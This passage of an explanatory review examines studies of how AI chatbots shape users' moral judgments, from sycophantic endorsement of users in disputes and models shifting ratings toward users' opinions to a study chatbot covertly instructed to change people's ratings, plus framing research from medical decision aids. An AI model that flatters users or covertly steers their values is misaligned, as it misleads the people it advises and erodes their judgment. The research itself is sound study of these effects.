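- On Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.
- On statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

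If this reading is right, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of general requests for advice.

The comparison has limits. The human endorsement rate for the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues selected only posts where the community had condemned the poster. In the other two collections, they counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For general advice, this left a median of 885 answers per model out of 3,027. Many of the rest may have helped with a plan without judging it, which a user could easily take as approval. In a 2025 preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues included the excluded answers and found that the models still endorsed users much more often than people did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have different rates.

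### What approval does to the user

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows the difference, on seven-point scales, between the ratings of people who received approval and those of people who received disapproval.

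| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute (2a) | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute (2b) | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own past dispute | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they had already made up their minds about the conflict. Judging from the percentages, people in the live chat rated themselves about 4.2 out of 7 after disapproval and 5.2 after approval, which is still a large change from one conversation.

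Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. After disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after approval. Writing a letter is closer to action than answering a survey question, but participants were not apologizing to someone who could respond.

These figures overstate what approval does on its own. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to do the opposite. There was no comparison group with a neutral chatbot or no chatbot. If criticism makes people doubt themselves, some of the difference must come from disapproval, and the experiments can't show how much. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had trouble creating a neutral comparison because people often read neutral replies as approval.

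The changes are also harder to evaluate in the live chats than in the imagined disputes, because nobody knew whether the participants had really been wrong. Some of those who felt more certain may have had good reason to. But the verdicts of both versions of the chatbot were fixed before the user typed anything, so neither was evidence about the conflict, and people still adjusted their judgments to match.

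Participants preferred the chatbot that approved. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more. They were also more willing to use it again (13% more in the live chat), which gives companies a reason not to fix the problem. Many described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, approval had a stronger effect on people who saw their adviser as more objective.

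In the same experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but an approving reply changed their judgments just as much. A warm tone made no difference to their judgments.

One likely reason for the effects is that approving replies mentioned the other person less often and gave less attention to their point of view. In this respect, sycophancy is also an emphasis frame. Telling the daughter "You've done more than anyone could ask" might be fair, but it directs her attention to her own efforts. Asking why her brother stays away would direct her attention to something she may not know.

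### When the user has already reached a verdict

Users can also influence a model by stating their moral opinion. Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, tested this on the flagship, Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4. The models rated 25 morally ambiguous situations from −5 (unacceptable) to +5 (acceptable). In one, a financial analyst used unapproved software for a budget report because he thought it would reduce errors. Each model rated each situation first without a user's opinion and then after a user had given a rating of −5, −2, +2 or +5. The two extreme ratings came with a claim of "clear consensus".

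Zhou and colleagues measured how far the model moved toward the user:

sycophancy = |B − T| − |I − T|

B is the model's original rating, T is the user's rating, and I is the model's rating after seeing the user's. A positive score means the model ended up closer to the user. For example, Mini originally rated situations about care and harm −1.72 on average. When the user rated them −5, Mini's average fell to −4.09. Its distance from the user's rating shrank from 3.28 to 0.91, so the sycophancy score is about 2.4.

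The researchers tested each model on five kinds of moral situation, which gives 15 comparisons for each user rating. The models' ratings moved significantly toward the user's in 11 of the 15 comparisons when the user's rating was −5, in 10 when it was −2, in 7 when it was +2 and in none when it was +5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may make models adopt cautious judgments more readily than permissive ones.

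Another possible reason is that +5 was too far from the models' original ratings. Most of those were negative, so a user who gave +5 was making a much less plausible claim than one who gave −5. Mini's ratings fit this explanation. On the situations about care and harm, its average rose from −1.72 to 0.52 when the user mildly approved and gave +2, but only to −1.25 when the user gave +5 and insisted that everybody agreed.

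Mild disapproval from a user could also make a model more lenient. Nano gave situations about fairness and cheating an average rating of −4.19 by itself and −2.12 after a user rated them −2. Zhou and colleagues correctly count this as movement toward a negative opinion, even though the model's rating became less negative.

Each comparison rests on only five situations, all written by AI, and the models had to answer with a number and no explanation. The paper also prints one of the flagship's original ratings as both 1.30 and −1.30, so its results need extra caution. Real users rarely attach a score to their opinions and are more likely to write "I can't believe he did this." The experiment doesn't show how much such a remark would change a model's rating.

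### The same dispute from two sides

In most disputes, at least two people could ask an assistant for advice. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which models endorsed both sides of the same moral conflict, depending on who was asking. If the daughter and her brother each described their argument about the care home, an assistant might endorse both sides.

| | The daughter | Her brother |
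|---|---|---|
| The account | "I do everything for Dad. My brother never helps, and now he calls me cruel for looking at care homes." | "My sister wants to put Dad in a home against his wishes because it would be easier for her." |
| A sycophantic answer | "You're not cruel. You're exhausted, and you're trying to keep him safe." | "You're right to object. Your father's wishes should come first." |
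| Values stressed | Safety and the strain on her | Her father's wishes |
| What the answer leaves out | Why her brother objects, and what her father wants | How much care she provides, and whether their father is safe |

Each answer contains some truth, since the daughter may well be exhausted and her father's wishes do matter. But each answer stresses the value that supports the person asking and accepts that person's account of the other person. If the results of Cheng and colleagues apply here, both users would become more certain that they are right and less willing to apologize. They might also trust the assistant more as a result.

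The assistant could give the daughter a more useful answer by acknowledging how much she is doing while still treating her account as incomplete. It could ask whether her brother knows how many nights she has spent at the house, and whether he objects to any care home or only to a move this year. It shouldn't assume that he has a good excuse, because she may be describing him accurately.

None of these experiments gave assistants to both sides of a real dispute, so nobody has measured whether such advice makes families less likely to agree. The father, who would have to move, might not be part of either conversation.

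## Recommendations, longer conversations and whether the change lasts

An assistant can influence a moral judgment most directly by recommending an option. "I would keep him at home for now" gives the daughter no new information about her father, but she may still give it some weight. Researchers can isolate this effect fairly well by giving two groups opposite recommendations on the same case. Longer conversations are harder to interpret because they mix recommendations with arguments, questions and emphasis. But the two main experiments that retested people weeks later both used conversations, so the evidence on whether a change lasts is also harder to interpret.

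### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and ChatGPT gave arguments for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. They kept three answers on each side. Each participant read one of these answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor", and then judged the switch case or the footbridge case.

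The advice changed judgments in both cases. In the footbridge case, 63% of people thought it right to push the man after ChatGPT recommended the sacrifice, compared with 25% after it advised against it. Most people reject the push when nobody advises them, so the recommendation reversed the majority view.

These percentages cover only the 767 of 1,851 recruits (41%) who could say afterward who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues had planned this exclusion in advance, and it makes sense to leave out people who didn't read the advice. But the average effect on everyone who saw the advice was presumably smaller. The exclusion may also have removed some people who rejected the advice, since someone who had just decided against pushing could misremember the advice as agreeing with them.

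The experiment had no group without advice, so it couldn't show whether both recommendations had an effect. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports a study in Japan that included such a group. Of 111 people who answered without advice, 50.5% approved of the switch and 22.5% of the push. In a second sample, advice in either direction changed answers to the switch case, but Ikeda found no significant effect in the footbridge case, where Krügel and colleagues had found the larger effect. With more than 100 people per group, a gap of 38 percentage points would have been hard to miss. The country, the text of the advice (from GPT-4) and the way the researchers screened participants could all explain the different results.

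Krügel and colleagues also asked people whether they would have made the same judgment without advice, and 80% said yes. This isn't good evidence that people underestimate the influence of advice. In the footbridge case, the two groups advised by ChatGPT ended up 38 percentage points apart. If a group without advice would have fallen between them, the advice changed the judgments of a net 19 in 100 people per group on average, close to the 20% who said they would have judged differently.

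The judgments people said they would have made without advice are stronger evidence. If the 20% who admitted to being influenced had been the people who actually were, these hypothetical judgments would have been about the same in both groups. But they still differed according to the advice, and in three of the four comparisons the gap was not significantly smaller than the gap between people's actual judgments. So people may have been right about how often advice influences judgments but wrong about whether it had influenced theirs. They also thought other participants were easier to influence, since only 67% said that others would have made the same judgment without advice.

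### Advice without reasons

A chatbot's answer usually contains arguments as well as a verdict, and either could influence users. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this by deleting the arguments. They took one answer on each side from the earlier experiment and showed each one either in full or cut down to the sentence containing the advice. The table shows the share of 1,269 people who thought it right to push the man off the footbridge.

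| Named adviser | Reasons given | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The reasons didn't make the advice more persuasive under either label. Judging from the percentages and group sizes, they could plausibly have added at most about 3 percentage points to the gap for ChatGPT and 11 to the gap for the advisor. People did notice the reasons, since they rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it included them (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they followed it no more often.

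The footbridge case may be an unusually poor test of whether an assistant's reasons affect moral judgments, because people already know them. The case itself mentions the five lives, and the objection to pushing a stranger to his death is obvious to most people.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts instead. In one, a person has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds a buyer who would pay $300. In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o that favored either the self-interested or the generous option in six such conflicts. The two kinds of advice produced average judgments about 13 to 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

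A later experiment with 663 people varied the reasons an AI assistant gave for its advice. Participants first judged one of two conflicts, then asked the assistant, called AdviceAI, questions of their choice, and then read its recommendation to take the self-interested option. One group also read sensible reasons for it, another read a neutral restatement of the case after it, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels approve of the higher price.

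Judgments moved an average of 6.9 points toward the self-interested option after the recommendation without reasons. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points after the sensible reasons, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. The absurd reasons instead moved judgments 6.9 points toward the generous option. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

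These numbers don't quite support the conclusion that good reasons added nothing. A rough calculation from the reported statistics gives a margin of about 4 points either way around the 3-point difference, so good reasons might have added nothing or might have doubled the effect of the bare recommendation. The footbridge experiment rules out a large benefit more convincingly, but the reasons in that case were less likely to be new to participants.

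### An escape or a quick check

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people take advice to escape from the dilemma. Both options in the footbridge case are terrible, and a recommendation offers relief from the unpleasant choice between them, whether or not it comes with reasons. *Justification optional* (2026), the published version of their study, says only that advice "might" offer this escape.

They also found signs that people justify their decision afterward. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice considered it less of a moral authority than those who followed the advisor considered the advisor. But participants rated the same text as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79 when it included reasons), perhaps to make up for the missing authority. Ikeda's results also fit the idea of an escape, since people who find decisions difficult and tend to second-guess them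 were more influenced by advice, while trust in AI made no difference.

Landes and colleagues propose instead that people quickly check each piece of advice and follow it if it seems good enough. The absurd reasons would fail this check, while a recommendation without reasons passes because nothing about it looks wrong. If people simply wanted to escape the decision, they might be expected to accept the absurd reasons too. It also isn't obvious that anyone needs to escape a question about selling a laptop.

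People seem to check the answer rather than the adviser. In another experiment with 490 people, AdviceAI first answered several questions either helpfully or uselessly. One useless answer told a participant whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version −33 and the helpful one 38. Everyone then read sensible advice about the laptop conflict or a similar one. Self-interested and generous advice moved judgments 24 points apart after the helpful answers and 29 points apart after the useless ones, so a poor track record evidently did little to protect people. Landes and colleagues had chosen these two conflicts partly because the advice had worked on them before, so the effect would probably be smaller on a typical conflict.

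The two explanations can both be true, since someone who wants relief may still reject advice that is obviously nonsense. None of these experiments measured distress or relief. A better test would vary how painful the dilemma is and keep the advice the same. If people follow advice to escape distress, it should influence them more when the dilemma is more painful.

A bare recommendation may also bring reasons to mind, a possibility that neither explanation covers. A person who reads "sell the laptop for more money" can work out the argument without help, especially when the next sentences mention the $300. The recommendation would then work much like an emphasis frame, by directing attention to one side of the case. If so, some apparent deference is people reasoning about considerations that the assistant selected for them. The experiments can't distinguish this from people simply taking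 the assistant's word.

If any of these explanations is right, the daughter would have little protection against a fluent recommendation that was wrong for her father. An assistant will rarely give her reasons as bad as those in the squirrel example, and its answer could pass a quick check even if it didn't account for his falls.

### When people think a machine wrote the advice

Other studies seem to suggest that people resist moral advice from AI. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people answers to moral and non-moral dilemmas, some written by people and some by models from the GPT-3.5 family. Participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with one model and 71% with a later one. In every type of dilemma, they agreed less with answers that they believed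 came from AI (d between 0.31 and 0.67).

The researchers didn't assign these beliefs, so the influence could run the other way. Someone who finds a justification cold or wrong may conclude that a machine wrote it. A third factor, such as word choice, could also produce the link. In one of the experiments, participants tended to attribute words about costs and benefits, such as "save" and "sacrificing", to AI, and similar words predicted disagreement. When Garcia and colleagues compared answers by their actual source, people agreed more with the models than with other people on the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as the footbridge.

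Experiments that assign the label at random avoid this problem and show much smaller effects. Landes and colleagues attributed the same advice to ChatGPT or to a fictional philosopher with a doctorate. People rated the philosopher as more reliable but followed the advice about equally. Ikeda found that advice from ChatGPT and from a human expert had similar effects, and Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers in four dissertation studies. The approving replies discussed earlier also changed people's judgments as much under an AI label as under a human one.

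The label may still have a modest effect. In all three of Krügel and colleagues' comparisons in the footbridge case, the gap was smaller when they named ChatGPT as the adviser, by 17 points in 2023 and by 14 and 5 points in the later experiment. They treat each difference as statistically negligible, but all three are in the same direction, so people may give advice slightly less weight when they know it comes from an AI.

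People discount AI advice more when asked whether they trust it. In four studies with more than 2,600 participants, people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones that gave the same advice, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. The preference can reverse when the advice isn't labelled as human or AI. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* describes an experiment in which people preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist 59.6% of the time. The daughter might honestly tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI with moral questions and still change her mind after reading its answer. Telling her that a machine wrote the answer would probably not prevent this.

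### Twenty dilemmas with a one-sided model

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One followed deontology, the view that morality depends on keeping to rules such as "do not kill". The other followed utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. In total, they had 6,106 exchanges with the chatbots, or two to three per person per dilemma.

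In a typical dilemma, a person who rejects a harmful act might care a lot about the rule against harm or very little about the outcome. To tell these two moral inclinations apart, Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013. It pairs each dilemma with a version in which the same harm achieves much less.

In an invented example, a doctor might reveal a patient's secret to stop an epidemic. This case is incongruent because the rule counts against revealing the secret, while the outcome counts in favor. If the doctor would only be sparing a few people a cold, the case is congruent because the rule and the outcome both count against revealing it.

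The method assumes that a person decides by the outcome with probability U. Otherwise the person applies the rule against harm with probability D, and accepts the harm if neither happens. In congruent dilemmas, both routes lead the person to reject the harm, so the expected share of rejections is U + (1 − U) × D. In incongruent dilemmas, only the rule does, so the share is (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves U, which gives the two formulas:

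U = share rejected in congruent dilemmas − share rejected in incongruent dilemmas

D = share rejected in incongruent dilemmas ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose two people each reject the harm in 5 of 10 incongruent dilemmas. They would look morally alike on an ordinary count, but their answers to the congruent dilemmas could show that they differ.

| Person | Rejects, congruent | Rejects, incongruent | U (outcomes) | D (rules) |
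|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 |
| B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 |

Person A cares about both rules and outcomes and finds the incongruent dilemmas hard. Person B cares less about either and accepts harm fairly often even when it achieves little. The second formula has no value for someone who decides purely by outcomes, because U is then 1 and it divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues left out one such person in the first study and four in the second.

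The next table gives the average inclinations in the first study. The scores appear to be standardized, so 0 is the average over all three sessions and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcomes | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
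| Outcome-based | Outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination that matched its principle and left the other inclination roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by a d of 0.90 on rules and 0.98 on outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, still medium to large.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the shift toward rules faded and the shift toward outcomes was stable, but the evidence for this contrast is thin. The averages fell by 0.23 and 0.16 respectively. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, which doesn't show that the two falls differ.

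The first study had no group that discussed the dilemmas with an undirected model, or that answered three times without any discussion. The difference between its two groups must still come from the chatbots, apart from chance and any effect of dropout (34 of the original 160 people didn't finish). But the study can't separate the effect of the chatbot's principle on each group from the effect of reconsidering the 20 dilemmas.

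It is also unclear whether participants adopted the principles. Lyu and colleagues argue that they did, since people who had merely gone along with a chatbot should have drifted back to their earlier judgments. But the final session used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants might just have remembered their verdicts on any cases they had talked through. To show that people had adopted a principle, the researchers would need to find the same shift on new dilemmas at the end.

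### From dilemmas to policies

In the second study by Lyu and colleagues, some of the 274 American participants discussed the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, while a comparison group judged them alone. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's inclination toward rules (d = 0.77) and weakened their inclination toward outcomes (d = −0.75). This weakening hadn't been clear in the first study. The outcome-based chatbot strengthened the inclination toward outcomes (d = 0.67). The comparison group spent less time on each dilemma, but extra thought alone couldn't easily explain why the two chatbots moved people in opposite directions.

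Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had no instructions to discuss, including free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and a ban on most private guns. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot strengthened participants' inclination toward rules, which lowered their agreement with 10 of the policies and their willingness to vote for each of the 11. They found no such effect for the outcome-based chatbot, possibly because people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy would achieve.

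The American left supports some of the policies on the list and the right supports others, so the pattern isn't a simple shift toward one party. Lyu and colleagues link the pattern to omission bias, since passing a new law is an action that might break a moral rule. If they are right, a rule-based assistant could make users more reluctant to change existing arrangements in general, on top of any status quo bias in its advice.

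This conclusion depends on indirect effects, each the product of two estimates. For example, the rule-based group scored 0.63 higher than the comparison group on the inclination toward rules. The reported indirect effect on agreement with the abortion policy was −0.52 on a seven-point scale, which implies that people who scored one unit higher on rules rated the policy about 0.8 points lower. Random assignment supports the first estimate, but the second is only a correlation. People with strong moral rules may, for instance, oppose abortion for religious reasons that a conversation about other dilemmas wouldn't give anyone else.

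An indirect effect doesn't mean that support differed between the groups, because the chatbot could have raised support in some other way that canceled the effect out. The simplest test for a difference is to compare average support for each policy in the randomly assigned groups. Participants rated the policies in the same session as the conversations, so the study doesn't show whether any effect on policy views lasts.

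### Five minutes with a hidden aim

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* makes the most striking claim about persistence, that the effects of a short conversation grew over the next two weeks. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. In the other four, it discussed something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

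The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Among the 47 people who returned, the ratings it pushed down fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 of them had ratings it pushed up, and these rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. The average for the other acts hardly changed.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones, would produce the same pattern. Suppose someone would rate the manager 6.5 on a typical day but gives an 8 because she is annoyed with her own boss. Her next rating will probably be lower, whatever a chatbot tells her. The direction of the push depended on the first rating, so every push except those from a rating of exactly 5 was in the direction that ratings would tend to drift anyway.

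In reply, the researchers split the acts that people hadn't discussed into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings changed significantly right after the chat about cats and dogs, while the ratings of discussed acts did. This is reasonable evidence that something in the moral conversations had an immediate effect, although for high ratings the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

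Their reply is less convincing for the follow-up two weeks later. By then, the high ratings of undiscussed acts had also fallen significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But because the ratings of undiscussed acts also fell, the conversations account for less of the total change after two weeks than they did at first. The relevant comparison is the total change, from first rating to last, for discussed and undiscussed acts that began with similar ratings.

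The study's overall persuasion score doesn't rule out regression to the mean. For discussed acts, the score treats movement in the direction the chatbot pushed as positive, so drift toward the middle raises it. For undiscussed acts, it treats rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift from the two ends tends to cancel out. The discussed acts could therefore score higher even if the chatbot had persuaded nobody.

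The claim that the effects grew is weaker still, because neither direction showed a significant change between the second and third ratings. The reported values of d also look large for the size of the shifts. Dividing the downward change after the conversation by the standard deviation of the ratings gives a d of about 0.6, not the reported 0.83.

A separate problem is that the harmless chats show what happens when people don't think about an act for five minutes, but not what happens when they discuss it with a chatbot that has no aim. Careful thought could by itself make extreme ratings more moderate, because people may think of excuses for the manager they had condemned or notice victims they had ignored. The researchers could have ruled this out by randomizing the direction of the push for every act, so that the chatbot sometimes argued for a more extreme rating.

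They also report that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that people found the moral chatbot and the harmless one about equally likable and convincing. But a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it keeps making excuses for the manager. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have given better evidence.

The change was mostly limited to the moral judgment the chatbot targeted. Right after the conversation, the chatbot had a small effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved, but by the follow-up this effect had disappeared from the overall score. Someone who came to see the manager's favoritism as less immoral didn't reliably want a lighter penalty.

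### How much of this is framing

None of these experiments compared equivalence frames. When Krügel and colleagues reduced ChatGPT's advice to a verdict without reasons, people given opposite verdicts still differed by about 54 points. Neither verdict was useful evidence, because the same chatbot had given both answers to the same question. The shift is therefore hard to justify, but it came from a recommendation rather than from how the facts were described.

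The conversations with the rule-based and outcome-based chatbots come closer to framing, since each chatbot stressed one kind of moral consideration throughout. But the conversations also contained real arguments, and a person convinced by a good argument has a reason to change their mind. The result is still uncomfortable, because people in the two groups started with similar views and moved apart depending on which half of the debate they heard. As with the value-framed chatbots that discussed defense spending, nobody can tell how much of the change came from emphasis and how much from the arguments themselves.

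The Hong Kong chatbot is the closest to a pure emphasis frame. To get a stricter rating, it was instructed to raise serious considerations, such as lasting harm and neglected alternatives. To get a more lenient one, it was to bring up pressure on the wrongdoer, missing information and ways to put things right. All of these can be true of the same act. The chatbot was also instructed to influence the user and hide the direction of that influence, instructions an assistant wouldn't normally have.

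An ordinary assistant can lean one way without such an instruction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more outcome-based from one version to the next. This kind of lean is probably less consistent than the principles Lyu and colleagues built into their chatbots, so its effect per conversation may be smaller. But many more people would encounter it, and over more than 20 dilemmas.

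Separating the causes would take a different experiment. Every participant would get the same facts and considerations for and against the care home. Some would get an answer mostly about the father's wishes, and others would get one mostly about his safety. Half of each group would also get a recommendation. A third group would discuss the case with an assistant that only asked questions. Two weeks later, everyone would judge a new case about a different family, so that they couldn't rely on remembering their earlier verdict.

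## What medical decision aids show about balanced presentation

Doctors faced the problem of framing long before AI assistants existed. Patients often have to choose between treatments when no single treatment is medically correct, for example when one would help them live longer but another would make their life easier. For about three decades, researchers have written decision aids for such choices, compared them with ordinary care in randomized trials, and debated what makes them fair. Probably no other field has worked as hard to inform people about value-laden choices without deciding for them.

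Most of these patients, like those who filled in advance directives, were deciding about their own care. Researchers have also tested a few decisions made for someone else, such as a newborn or a parent with dementia, which are closer to the daughter's question.

### Ninety survive, or ten die

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some participants read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead.

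| Stage | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| Five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Surgery kills some patients immediately but leaves more alive after five years than the alternative does. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% of people chose surgery when they read about survivors, and 58% when they read about deaths. The wording influenced doctors as well as patients and students.

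McNeil and colleagues thought the risk of dying during treatment explained the gap, because 10 deaths against none looks like a bigger difference than 90 survivors against 100. Macchi and Zulato suspect that people misread the numbers. Each death count includes the earlier deaths, but a reader may take the 32 deaths by one year as 32 more. Surgery then seems to kill 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 patients out of 100, and radiation 0 + 23 + 78 = 101. Survival counts are harder to misread, since the 68 people alive after a year must be among the 90 who survived the operation.

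Macchi and Zulato tested this on 180 Italian students. With the original wording, 64% chose surgery in the survival version and 22% in the mortality version. When the wording made clear that 22 more patients would die by one year and another 34 by five years, 73% and 71% chose surgery. In another experiment, 430 people read only about deaths. With the original wording, 17% chose surgery, compared with 69% when the text said how many "more" would die. Of those who chose radiation with the original wording, 45% said they did so for its long-term results, which are worse than surgery's.

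The clearer wording reduced the effect but may not have removed it. With 45 students in each group, the 2-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points, so an effect as large as the original 17 points is still possible. The experiments show that balance alone can't fix a misunderstanding, because an answer could give survivors and deaths equal space and the reader could still add up the deaths wrongly.

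### A decision for somebody else

In *Message framing and perinatal decisions* (Haward, Murphy and Lorenz, 2008), 292 adults read online about a baby likely to be born at 23 weeks and chose between resuscitation and comfort care. Half read the chances of survival and of survival without disability, while the other half read the chances of death and of disability among survivors.

Overall, 76% chose resuscitation. People chose it more often after reading about survival, but the researchers call this only a "strong trend". With 146 people per version, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The effect became statistically significant when the researchers controlled for religiousness, parenthood and beliefs about the sanctity of life. Such adjustments can make a comparison more precise, but participants reported their beliefs after reading the case, so the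 frame may have affected those answers too. The survival version had less influence on highly religious people, perhaps because many already had a firm view about preserving life.

In *Effects of description of options on parental perinatal decision-making*, Haward, John and colleagues (2012) gave 309 volunteers either detailed or brief descriptions of intensive care and comfort care, and also varied which option came first. Volunteers chose intensive care 37% of the time with detailed descriptions and 41% with brief ones. They chose it 40% of the time when comfort care came first and 37% when intensive care did. Neither difference was significant.

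This is a rare direct test of the order of options within one case, but it can rule out only a large effect. Its margin of error is about 11 points, slightly more than the typical effect of framing on an evenly divided choice. The researchers suggest that people already had clear preferences about such births. Yet only about 39% chose intensive care in this study, while 76% chose resuscitation in the earlier one. The samples and descriptions differed, and "resuscitation" may sound more like a rescue than "intensive care", although neither study tested this.

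### What the standards require

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards are a checklist for people who write or certify decision aids. To update it, 202 people from 26 countries, including patients, policy makers and researchers, voted in two rounds (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026, *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*). A change needed support from 66% of the voters in each of four groups (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025, *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*).

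The new version has 71 criteria. Seven are "qualifying", meaning that a text must meet them to count as a decision aid. Ten are "essential" for reducing the risk of harmful bias, and three of those apply only to screening tests. The other 54 are "enhancing", or desirable. The table shows the criteria that matter most for framing, with invented examples from the father's case.

| Criterion | Type | In the father's case |
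|---|---|---|
| List the options, including no change if relevant | Qualifying | Staying at home with no new help is on the list |
| Describe benefits and harms | Qualifying | A care home's company and its loss of privacy both appear |
| Ask what matters most, or describe what living with each result is like | Qualifying | The daughter considers how much weight safety and independence should have |
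| Present good and bad features in a balanced way | Essential | The care home doesn't get six benefits while home care gets one |
| Allow side-by-side comparison | Enhancing | Costs, falls and company each have a row |
| Give probabilities in both frames | Enhancing | "30 in 100 have a serious fall and 70 don't" |
| Use the same denominator and period for all options | Enhancing | Every rate is per 100 people per year |
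| Describe uncertainty | Enhancing | "Our best guess is 30, but it could be 20 to 40" |

The standards also favor absolute risks, which are event rates in a defined group over a defined period. Absolute risks prevent a common kind of exaggeration. Suppose that moving to a care home cuts serious falls from 30 to 20 per 100 people a year. "A third fewer falls" is true, but it would also be true of a cut from 3 to 2 per 1,000, which prevents only 0.1 falls per 100 people instead of 10.

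The rules aimed most directly at framing are desirable but not mandatory. An aid that gave survival rates but not death rates could pass every mandatory item, unless a reviewer judged it unbalanced. The voters also moved the criterion on uncertainty from essential to enhancing.

There is some disagreement about whether to list doing nothing as an option. In *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013) say a complete list should include it where relevant, but acknowledge that it would be odd to offer when experts agree that a patient needs treatment. They suggest that an aid could then explain what would happen without treatment but not present this as a reasonable choice. The same solution might suit a daughter whose father has already had several serious falls. She needs to know what is likely to happen if nothing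 changes, even if nobody would recommend leaving things as they are.

### Checking for balance

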